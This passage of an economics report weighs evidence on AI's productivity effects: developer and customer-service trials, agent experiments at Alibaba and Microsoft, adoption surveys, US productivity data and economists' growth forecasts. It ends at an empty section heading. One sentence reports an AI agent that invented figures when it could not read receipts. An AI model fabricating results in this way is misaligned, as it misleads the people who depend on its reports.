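The participants knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, so the result is weak evidence about programmers who are new to a project. But these experts were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, which is a strong reason for caution about self-reported productivity.

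METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. By then many participants used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger because developers kept some of the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial.

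### How the results compare with the forecasts

Some of these results are time savings and others are increases in output. The table converts them all to output per hour, which doubles when a task takes half as long.

| Workers and task | AI | Reported result | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,172 support agents, own work | GPT-3-based assistant | 15% more issues resolved per hour | +15% |
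| 453 professionals, set writing tasks | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 40% less time | +67% |
| Law students, set legal tasks | GPT-4 | 22% less time | +28% |
| Programmers, one set task | GitHub Copilot | 55.8% less time | +126% |
| 4,867 developers, own work | AI coding assistant | 26% more tasks completed | +26%, if hours were unchanged |
| 500 people, four set tasks | Early-2025 model | 61% more points per minute | +61%, counting quality |
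| 16 developers, own work | Early-2025 tools | 19% more time | −16% |
| 10 returning developers, own work | Late-2025 tools | 18% less time | +22% |
| 47 new developers, own work | Late-2025 tools | 4% less time | +4% |

Three of the nine results exceed the 57 percent in the substantial scenario, and one of those also exceeds the 123 percent in the extreme scenario. All three come from tasks that researchers set, while every result from people's own work is below 30 percent.

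If the workplace range of 15 to 30 percent pooled by Bengio and colleagues consisted entirely of time savings, it would equal 18 to 43 percent more output per hour, still less than 57 percent. The laboratory range, also treated as time savings, would equal 25 to 150 percent more output per hour, which includes the gains in both scenarios.

With workplace gains of 15 to 30 percent, Hulten's theorem implies that AI would raise total factor productivity by 1.0 to 1.9 percent in the substantial scenario, instead of about 3 percent. In the extreme scenario, the increase would be 2.5 to 4.7 percent instead of about 14 percent. The GDP gain would shrink by less, because most of it comes from extra capital.

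Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn against generalizing from such experiments to the whole economy because the results are specific to their settings. But forecasters have few better sources, so it matters whether each limitation raises or lowers the estimate.

### Why trials can overstate the gain

A trial's result depends heavily on which tasks the researchers pick. In AISI's trial, AI doubled points per minute when people had to explain information to others, mostly by cutting the time they took by 42 percent. It had no significant effect on any measure when they had to organize and plan work. A trial of the explaining task alone would have supported Merali's starting gain of 81 percent. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether adopting AI makes firms more productive, cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some tasks but made their work worse on tasks beyond its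 abilities.

Set tasks are also short and self-contained. People get clear instructions and all the material they need, and timing ends when they hand in the result. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that assigned tasks cannot show whether developers get more done in their jobs.

Extra work for colleagues may offset some of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer with AI submits 26 percent more code changes, and someone else has to review each one. The trial counts the extra changes but not the reviewer's extra hours. If the reviewer is in the comparison group, the trial overstates the benefit of AI even more, because the added reviewing slows that group down.

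Trials usually count every worker equally, but a national estimate should give more weight to highly paid work. In customer support and in the combined experiments with 4,867 developers, the least experienced people gained most. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer service staff at Alibaba, also found signs that an AI assistant disrupted the work of top performers. If better-paid workers gain less, the average across workers is too high for a national estimate. But less experienced people may gain more only on well-defined tasks, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that skilled people tend to benefit more when tasks are complex and open-ended.

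### Why trials can understate the gain

Trials take a long time to run and publish, and models improve within months, so a 2030 forecast based on the average result of the support and writing trials assumes no progress since GPT-3.5.

METR's second trial shows how enthusiasm for AI can distort measurements of its effect. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Others refused to take part at all, though the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed.

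The measured saving can be much too low if developers keep the tasks that AI speeds up most out of a trial. Suppose AI halves the time for a quarter of a developer's work and saves 5 percent on the rest. The true saving is about 16 percent, but if the developer keeps the first group of tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5 percent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and estimates a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks matter, though it cannot show how much time AI would have saved on them.

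Agents also make time harder to measure. Developers often did other work while an agent ran, so the hours they recorded for a task could include time spent on something else. Some also said that the quality of their work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. Measuring only time misses these differences, which could bias the result in either direction.

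Practice probably raises the gain as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find evidence that the assistant helped support agents learn, which a one-hour experiment would miss. But the benefit may not last without the tool. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found that AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people, but differences in skill remained in a follow-up exercise without AI. This matters little for an output forecast as long as people keep their access to AI, unless they must check its work using skills they no longer practise.

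By 2026, workers' own estimates of their gains from AI had risen far above the trial results. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. A doubling would be close to the gain in the extreme scenario. METR doubts that the gains are this large, partly because its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates. The direction of change is credible, since METR's interviews and second trial also suggest that developers now gain more than in early 2025.

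### Agents that replace part of the work

Nearly all of these trials measure how much faster a person works with AI. The large forecasts depend on AI doing tasks in a person's place, which accounts for 75 percent of AI use in the substantial scenario and 90 percent in the extreme one. An agent can also save the time that a worker with an assistant still spends reading, deciding and correcting, if nobody needs to do those things.

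The most informative trial of such an agent took place at Alibaba in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 chats by 647 customer service workers. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an agent that handled chats about standard problems by itself. A worker took over if the agent got stuck, if software detected that the customer was frustrated, or if the worker chose to. The table compares these workers' results with those of the workers who had no agent. Customers rated chats on a five-point scale.

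| Type of chat | Share | Chat time | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% of the agent's chats | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Handed over for a technical problem | 44% of the agent's chats | +19.1% | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in | 12% of the agent's chats | +9.5% | −0.52 |
| Handed over because of frustration | 9% of the agent's chats | +40.8% | −0.93 |
| All chats suitable for the agent | 5.8% of all chats | −16.8% | −0.41 |
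| All other chats | 94.2% of all chats | −1.8% | +0.09 |
| All chats | 100% | −3.2% | No clear change |

The agent saved almost two thirds where it succeeded but 3.2 percent across the whole job, because it finished only about 2 percent of all chats alone. Failed attempts took time, and frustrated customers were more likely to contact the company again after the handover. When the agent finished a chat alone, customers came back no more often than after a chat with a person, so the lower ratings probably reflect its manner more than its solutions.

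More than half of the overall reduction seems to have come from chats that the agent never touched. Workers with an agent switched away from these chats less often, and customers rated the chats slightly higher. A formula that adds up savings task by task would leave out this benefit. The 64.6 percent figure is also the wrong input for such a formula, because it measures the length of the chat. The worker's own effort probably fell by more, since the worker only had to supervise.

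*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of an agent that sorts reported phishing emails. In the trial, 167 security analysts sorted real emails with and without the agent. Analysts with the agent could find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83 percent of that gain came from letting the agent close, without human review, the cases it classified as harmless. When analysts with the agent still reviewed every email, they spent about as much time in total as those without it.

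The figure of 6.5 is based on an agent that makes no mistakes, as in the sample. For a less accurate agent and a queue with more malicious emails, Bono calculates a factor of 3.1, still a gain of about 210 percent. Having people check everything would lose most of the gain without making the process safe. When Bono planted malicious emails that the agent appeared to have cleared, analysts who saw its verdict missed 46 percent of them, compared with 17 percent for analysts without the agent.

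Two other experiments tested AI as a replacement for a colleague. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work on advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Teams with an agent made 50 percent more ads per worker, and the ads had better text. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, found that individuals with AI did as well as teams without it in a product-innovation experiment. If this finding held beyond the proposal stage, a company could get the same result with considerably less labour.

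Data on ordinary use give much larger figures. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) estimate that an agent sold by Perplexity cuts the time a task takes from 269 minutes to 36, which would raise output per hour by about 650 percent. They compared nearly identical requests to the agent and to Perplexity's search product, but the 269 minutes include an estimate of the time people would need to finish the work themselves. PPC Land points out that Perplexity supplied the data and employs three of the four researchers. The estimate is weak evidence for a national gain near that size, but it makes a large saving on suitable tasks more plausible.

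Unreliability is a bigger obstacle to replacing workers than speed or cost. eWeek's *AI Agents vs Human Workers* describes a comparison in which agents worked 88 percent faster than people and cost 90 to 96 percent less, while the extreme 2030 scenario needs a cost cut of only 55 percent. But the agents succeeded less often, and one invented figures when it could not read some receipts. Benchmarks of professional work show that newer agents fail less often, so the saving that remains after the cost of correcting errors should have grown.

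For tasks that an agent can finish alone, a gain of 57 percent is therefore modest, and 123 percent is achievable. Either figure is much harder to justify as an average for all the work that AI touches, because the Alibaba trial shows how quickly handovers reduce the average gain. No workplace trial supports Merali's 175 percent as an average across a fifth of the economy's work, although it could prove right if agents come to finish most of that work unaided.

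Better evidence is coming. AISI plans to test agents on its set of common work tasks with minimal human input. Researchers from Harvard Business School have registered *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a comparison of several kinds of agents at a large company. In *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026), a trial that runs until July 2027, employees of a large consulting firm train their own agents.

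## Evidence from adoption, firms and national statistics

The gains measured in trials raise national output only if firms use AI for much of their work and the extra work goes into products that customers buy. So far, much of the gain has not reached national output.

### How many firms and workers use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent did between November 2025 and January 2026. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so weighting by employment raises the figure to 32 percent. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent until early May 2026, and that 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using it within six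 months.

Other surveys count users differently and get very different results.

| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI in any business function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| US firms whose workers use AI for work tasks, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 41% |
| Individuals in the US who use generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
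| Firms in four countries that use AI, according to their executives | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 69% |
| US workers for whom AI now does a task once given to a colleague or contractor | July 2026 | 20% |

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) quotes the figure for individuals from a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The 69 percent figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Yotzov and colleagues think published estimates differ so much because of timing, question wording, the mix of firms and who answers.

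Much of the apparent doubling in the share of firms using AI since mid-2025 probably comes from a change in the Census Bureau's survey question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about any business function. A note by the Federal Reserve (2026) implies that about 9 percent of firms used AI in mid-2025 by the old definition. Allen's figure for growth under the old question, 68 percent in the year to September 2025, is a better guide to the speed of adoption than the doubling.

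None of these figures measures how much work AI does. If a company has 100 employees and only its marketing manager uses a chatbot, the survey counts the company as a user, and the weighted figure includes all 100 employees. Among firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

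Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks in knowledge work. Among people who do a given task, the share who use AI for it ranges from 25 percent for maintaining records to 57 percent for designing software. But AI does all or nearly all of the task for only 10 percent of those who design software, and for less than 7 percent of those who do any of the other tasks. Workers reported saving time on 37 percent of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53 percent of those where it did most or all of it. About one in six tasks took longer than before.

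The time savings are still modest. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of recent users said AI had saved them less than an hour, and 31 percent said one to two hours. If 41 percent of all workers saved two hours of a 40-hour week, the savings would equal about 2 percent of all working time.

### Why adoption follows an S-shaped curve

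New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. The standard description is the logistic curve, in which the share of users grows fastest when it is halfway to its ceiling:

yearly rise in share = r × share × (1 − share ÷ ceiling)

The constant r sets the initial speed. Early growth is slow because firms learn from existing users, who are few at first. With r = 0.69 and a ceiling of 100 percent, a share of 10 percent grows to 18 percent after one year, 31 after two, 47 after three and 78 after five. With a ceiling of 40 percent, it grows to a similar 16 percent after one year, but to only 37 after five. Early adoption data therefore give little information about where adoption will stop.

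After a firm first uses AI, a second adoption curve begins as AI spreads from task to task within the firm. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 US finance executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). The executives named immature technology, untrained staff and privacy among the main obstacles to investing in AI. The typical firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. The median for larger firms was $300,000, but only $258 per employee.

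Firms that already do a lot of digital work tend to adopt AI sooner. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2025) compared firms that faced different pressure to offer remote work during the pandemic, for example because their employees had long commutes. Raising the remote share of a firm's jobs by 10 percentage points increased its share of job advertisements asking for generative AI skills by at least 0.6 percentage points by 2024. Remote work had led these firms to hire people with technical skills, which then made AI easier to adopt. Firms without such skills will probably take longer, so the pace of early adopters is a poor basis for predicting how quickly they will adopt AI.

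### From more code to more software

Software is the best industry for tracing AI's effect from a task to a finished product, because developers leave records at every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* compares developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same calendar week one year earlier. The earlier date makes it less likely that the comparison group was already using AI. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

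| Measure | Level with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the decline to the work people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Their results imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

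The shortfall need not be permanent, even if the elasticity is low. Suppose writing code were half of all software work and came to take no time. With an elasticity of 0.25, output would rise by only 26 percent if developers spent no more time on the other half, but it would reach 2.5 times its original level if they moved all their freed time there. Part of the shortfall may therefore exist because teams have not yet reorganized.

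Counting releases can also understate the gain, since each release may contain more improvements than before. But people's total use of new apps in the three months after release has not increased in any of the four marketplaces studied, even though the number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Either the additional apps are poor or users need time to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, where AI could be more useful.

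*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to double within a year the number of pull requests they merged, meaning changes accepted into the company's code. The 802 developers in the data had unlimited access to AI tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

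To separate AI from other causes, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent, much less than the doubling in the raw data. Two other methods give immediate gains of only 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant. These methods probably understate the effect, because they attribute the company-wide surge in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

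The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose more than the total, so the developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Human review did not keep up with the increase. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, but the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, although some design problems take years to show.

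At the company studied by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The weaker result for older code matters for the national total because many established companies depend on old software. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. At about $10,000 a year, AI costs far less than a developer, but forecasters can no longer treat it as free. He and colleagues consider the company so favourable to AI that its gains are better read as an upper bound than as an industry average.

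### Pay, hours and jobs

Large productivity gains could eventually appear in wages or working hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked their answers to official records. They found no difference between chatbot users and similar non-users in how pay and hours had changed two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for daily users and for workplaces that encouraged AI.

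This evidence is strong on pay but weaker on output. About 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, so they could have produced more in the same hours for the same pay. Company accounts might have shown such a gain, but the available ones end in 2022. The pay records end in December 2024, before coding agents became common.

US payroll data suggest a larger effect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, used records from the payroll company ADP to estimate that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes, but it was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots, so something other than employers' own use of AI probably caused the Danish decline.

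### What executives report

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent of executives said AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. Those in the US expected 2.25 percent, or about 0.7 percentage points a year, which is roughly 40 percent of the pace needed for a 20 percent gain in ten years.

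Baslandze and colleagues provide the most direct estimate of how much growth already comes from using AI. They calculate that AI raised labour productivity by about 0.6 percent in 2025, based on the changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to it. For 2026, the executives' expectations imply gains of 1.6 percent at smaller firms and 2.4 percent at larger ones. The two surveys are compatible, since an average gain of 0.6 percent could mean that a tenth of firms gained 6 percent and the rest gained nothing.

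The 0.6 percent is a rough figure because executives chose from ranges such as 1 to 5 percent, and Baslandze and colleagues used the midpoints. The gains came mostly from better products and from reaching or serving customers more effectively. A firm that wins customers from a competitor increases its own revenue per worker but adds nothing to national output, so adding up firms' gains can overstate the national gain. On the other hand, executives perceived larger productivity gains than their revenue and employment figures implied, perhaps because sales lag behind improvements in quality.

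The executives' answers, weighted to represent the economy, imply that AI will reduce employment by only about 500,000 jobs in 2026, less than 0.4 percent of the total. Large firms expect to cut jobs, while smaller firms expect to add a few.

### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and growth over the full year was 2.4 percent. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year, well above the 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

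Revisions to productivity statistics can be as large as the estimated effects of AI. In March 2026, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reduced its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That revision and a new quarter of data raised average growth in output per hour since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. Over six years, a change of that size adds more than 1 percent to output per hour, about twice the gain that executives attributed to AI for 2025.

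The timing also suggests that AI did not start the acceleration. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates it to the beginning of 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. A year later, only 5 percent of firms used AI by the Census Bureau's old definition. AI could still have helped sustain the growth since then.

Part of the latest jump may be due to the business cycle. In the third quarter, output rose at a 4.9 percent annual rate while hours worked did not change. Employers added only 63,000 jobs a month, and Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the surge in productivity could explain the weak hiring. But weak hiring could also explain the surge, because firms that are nervous about hiring can get more out of their existing staff for a while. Productivity growth then slows once they start to recruit,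 so one year of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The labour share fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The decline began long before generative AI, although one would also expect the share to fall if AI were replacing workers.

Investment in AI has a much more visible effect on GDP than its use does. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7 percent. Slashdot's *Without Data Centers, GDP Growth Was 0.1% in the First Half* reports a calculation by the economist Jason Furman that, without investment in information-processing equipment and software, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. This comparison exaggerates AI's contribution because it does not subtract imported equipment, which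 adds nothing to domestic production. Construction also counts towards GDP whether or not anyone later uses the data centre productively, so a building boom is not evidence that AI has made office work more efficient.

### Output that the statistics miss

Official US figures understate one part of the AI boom. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical chip. Nvidia designs the chip in the United States, pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make it and sells it abroad to a server maker for $40,000. An American data centre then buys a server containing the chip for $50,000. GDP statistics add $50,000 for the investment and subtract $50,000 for the import, so the net effect is zero.

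Nvidia's $30,000 should count as a US export. But the chip never crosses the US border on its way to the server maker, so the sale does not appear in customs records, and no foreign company pays separately for the design. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, confirmed to Epoch AI that it lacks the necessary data.

Epoch AI estimates that GDP growth over the past year was about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported, using Nvidia's US operating income as a stand-in for the missing output. If Nvidia's profits kept growing exponentially, the gap would approach 2 points a year by the end of 2028. The estimate is approximate. Some chips may enter the country at cost, which would make the gap smaller, but operating income also leaves out some US expenses that should count toward the missing output.

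GDP calculated from incomes includes Nvidia's profits. But it was 0.9 percent lower than the usual measure in early 2026, so other errors in the accounts must be at least that large.

Goldman Sachs economists found a related gap in 2025, estimating that AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it missing from official figures (Fortune, 2025). That is about half a percent of GDP over nearly three years. Both corrections concern the production of AI equipment, so they raise AI's contribution to GDP but do not show that AI users have become more productive.

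Improvements in AI quality are harder to measure. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) cites Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey's estimate that spending on AI computing is roughly $250 billion a year, or about 0.8 percent of GDP. Each dollar buys more computing as chips improve, and Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. If statisticians counted that entire improvement as extra output, this spending would add about 2 percentage points to annual growth (0.8 × ln 13).

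That would be far too much, because a task does not become thirteen times as valuable when its price falls to a thirteenth. Businesses also buy much of the computing, and GDP counts these purchases only through the final products those businesses sell. Still, even a small part of this adjustment would matter as much as the gain executives report.

### Where a path to 20 percent would be by now

If AI had been raising productivity steadily towards a 20 percent gain over the ten years from the end of 2022, output per hour would now be about 7 percent higher than it would have been without AI. A gain that large is very unlikely, because productivity has grown only 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, which adds up to 5.4 percent. Even if AI had caused all of that extra growth, including the part before ChatGPT, the gain would be less than 7 percent.

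A steady path that began more recently fits the data no better. It would add 1.8 percentage points a year to trend growth of 1.5 to 2.2 percent, so productivity should have grown by 3.3 to 4.0 percent over the past year. Actual growth was 2.4 percent, or about 2.7 percent if Nvidia's missing output is included.

But adoption follows an S-shaped curve, so there is little reason to expect steady gains. The table compares two hypothetical logistic curves. In both, AI has raised output by 1 percent by the end of 2026 and is adding about 0.5 points a year, close to what executives reported for 2025. One levels off at 3 percent, while the other reaches 20 percent at the end of 2036.

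| End of year | Gain on the path to 3% | Gain on the path to 20% | Difference in growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0% | 1.0% | about 0 |
| 2027 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.1 points |
| 2028 | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.5 points |
| 2029 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 1.1 points |
| 2030 | 2.7% | 6.3% | 1.8 points |
| 2036 | 3.0% | 20.0% | |

The difference between these paths is still too small to see in productivity statistics. In 2027 it is smaller than the amount by which the latest annual figure was revised within a single month, and in 2028 the business cycle could easily hide it. By 2029 or 2030, it should be visible even in noisy data. Until then, the share of work that AI completes, and how much of that work reaches customers, will be more informative than GDP.

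## What economists, forecasters and the public expect

Economists cannot yet tell from national statistics whether they are seeing a small gain from AI or the start of a large one, so forecasts still depend heavily on judgement. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, working with economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). The questionnaire took about eight hours on average.

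The median economist, AI expert and superforecaster each expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2029, and the median member of the public expected 2.4 percent. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent over the next few years and 1.7 percent in the long run, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

### The "rapid" scenario

Respondents also forecast growth under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days. In the rapid one, AI systems match or outdo "the best human minds and workers". They shorten years of research to months or days, outperform every freelance programmer, bookkeeper and paralegal, and write prize-winning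 novels. In that scenario, robots can also fix the plumbing in any home and do every job in an advanced factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, and an ability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a professional. Economists give the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. They would probably give a higher chance to AI mastering digital work alone, because the rapid scenario includes robots and so goes well beyond digital work.

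The table shows each group's average probability for the rapid scenario and median growth forecasts. The last column shows how much larger the economy would be in 2050 under the rapid scenario than in the group's overall forecast. The 25 percent is the institute's figure, and the others come from applying its method to the other groups' medians.

| Group | Probability of rapid | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid | Larger by 2050 |
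|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 25% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 52% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 39% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 40% |

No group's median comes near the growth of 30 percent a year that the GATE model produces, but the ranges are wide. For 2045–49 under the rapid scenario, the median economist gave an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent a year.

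### A generation, not a decade

The 25 percent figure for economists comes from comparing a US economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 with one of $43.7 trillion. The institute used the median forecasts for 2025–29 and 2045–49 and assumed that growth changes steadily between those periods. The same method gives the gap at earlier dates and the gap relative to the slow scenario, which is closer to a no-AI path.

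| Economists' forecasts compared | Start of 2030 | Start of 2035 | Start of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid, against overall forecast | 4% | 8% | 25% |
| Rapid, against slow | 7% | 14% | 41% |
| Moderate, against slow | 3% | 6% | 19% |
| Overall forecast, against slow | 2% | 5% | 13% |

Even if AI surpasses people at nearly everything by 2030, the median economist's forecasts imply that output would be 20 percent above the slow scenario only around 2039, and 20 percent above the overall forecast only around 2046. Output without AI would be lower than in the slow scenario, so a 20 percent gain over it would come somewhat earlier, though probably not within ten years.

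GDP also understates the productivity gains these economists expect. Under the rapid scenario, they expect 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 58.3 percent in their overall forecast. Their labour productivity forecasts for businesses outside farming imply that output per hour would be about 39 percent higher by 2050 under the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast.

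The forecasts for 2025–29 are weak evidence about the effects of very capable AI, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, a year after that period ends. Someone who expected AI to transform the economy in 2031 could give a low figure for 2025–29 without contradicting themselves. The forecasts for 2045–49 are more informative.

In written explanations summarized by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists most often argued that firms take a long time to put a new technology to use. Others pointed to the years needed to build power plants and data centres, or to trade wars, ageing and lower immigration. Trade wars, ageing and lower immigration would reduce growth with or without AI, so they can explain a low growth forecast but not a small estimate of AI's effect on output. One economist expected AI to add about 2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, but other trends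 to cancel part of the gain.

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent growth a year would make the economy 20 percent larger by 2050 than it would be under typical official forecasts, which put growth at 2.0 percent until 2030 and 1.7 percent afterwards. Part of that difference must have causes other than AI, because the same economists expect long-run growth of 2.0 percent, above the official 1.7 percent, even in the slow scenario.

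### Disagreement about AI's effects

Cunningham concluded from his 2025 compilation that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about the economics. The Forecasting Research Institute reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29. Differences over the probability of the rapid scenario account for 0.3 percent of the variance, and differences over growth within a given scenario account for 16.1 percent. Nearly all the rest is each economist's own uncertainty.

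The first number is so small because economists' disagreement about the probability of the rapid scenario changes expected growth by little more than 0.1 percentage points. In the raw answers, the middle half of economists put that probability between 7 and 20 percent, and the scenario adds about one point to growth. When all of them assume the rapid scenario, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranges from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

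The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios. This understates disagreement about AI's abilities, because economists disagree most about how likely the slow scenario is, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 17 to 60 percent. The understatement is not large enough to reverse the result. Growth differs by only 0.6 points between the two scenarios, so this disagreement changes expected growth by about 0.26 points, while forecasts within either scenario vary by 0.7 or 0.8 points.

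A similar split for 2050 is harder to interpret. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may still disagree about AI in 2045, and the method counts this as a disagreement about economics. One respondent expected AI to reach the rapid level by 2050 in every scenario. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it covers both AI that just meets the description and AI far beyond it. The finding holds for mainstream economists' views of the next few years, but it doesn't show that they would still disagree with the builders of explosive-growth models if both sides assumed the same AI.

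Differences in expected adoption explain only part of the gap between economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts. AI experts tend to project a faster spread than economists do, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). In the institute's survey, however, economists expected generative AI to assist with 62 percent of work hours by 2050 under the rapid scenario, and AI experts expected 60 percent. Yet the economists forecast growth of 3.5 percent and the AI experts 5.3 percent. The two groups seem to disagree about how much output AI adds, including through work it does without a person, which a measure of assisted hours leaves out.

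The economists expected AI to assist with 10 percent of work hours by 2030, up from about 3 percent in late 2024, and with 24 percent in the rapid scenario. These figures are low for AI that can outperform every bookkeeper and programmer, and they are consistent with the written explanations, which emphasized slow adoption.

### Who took part, and what has happened since

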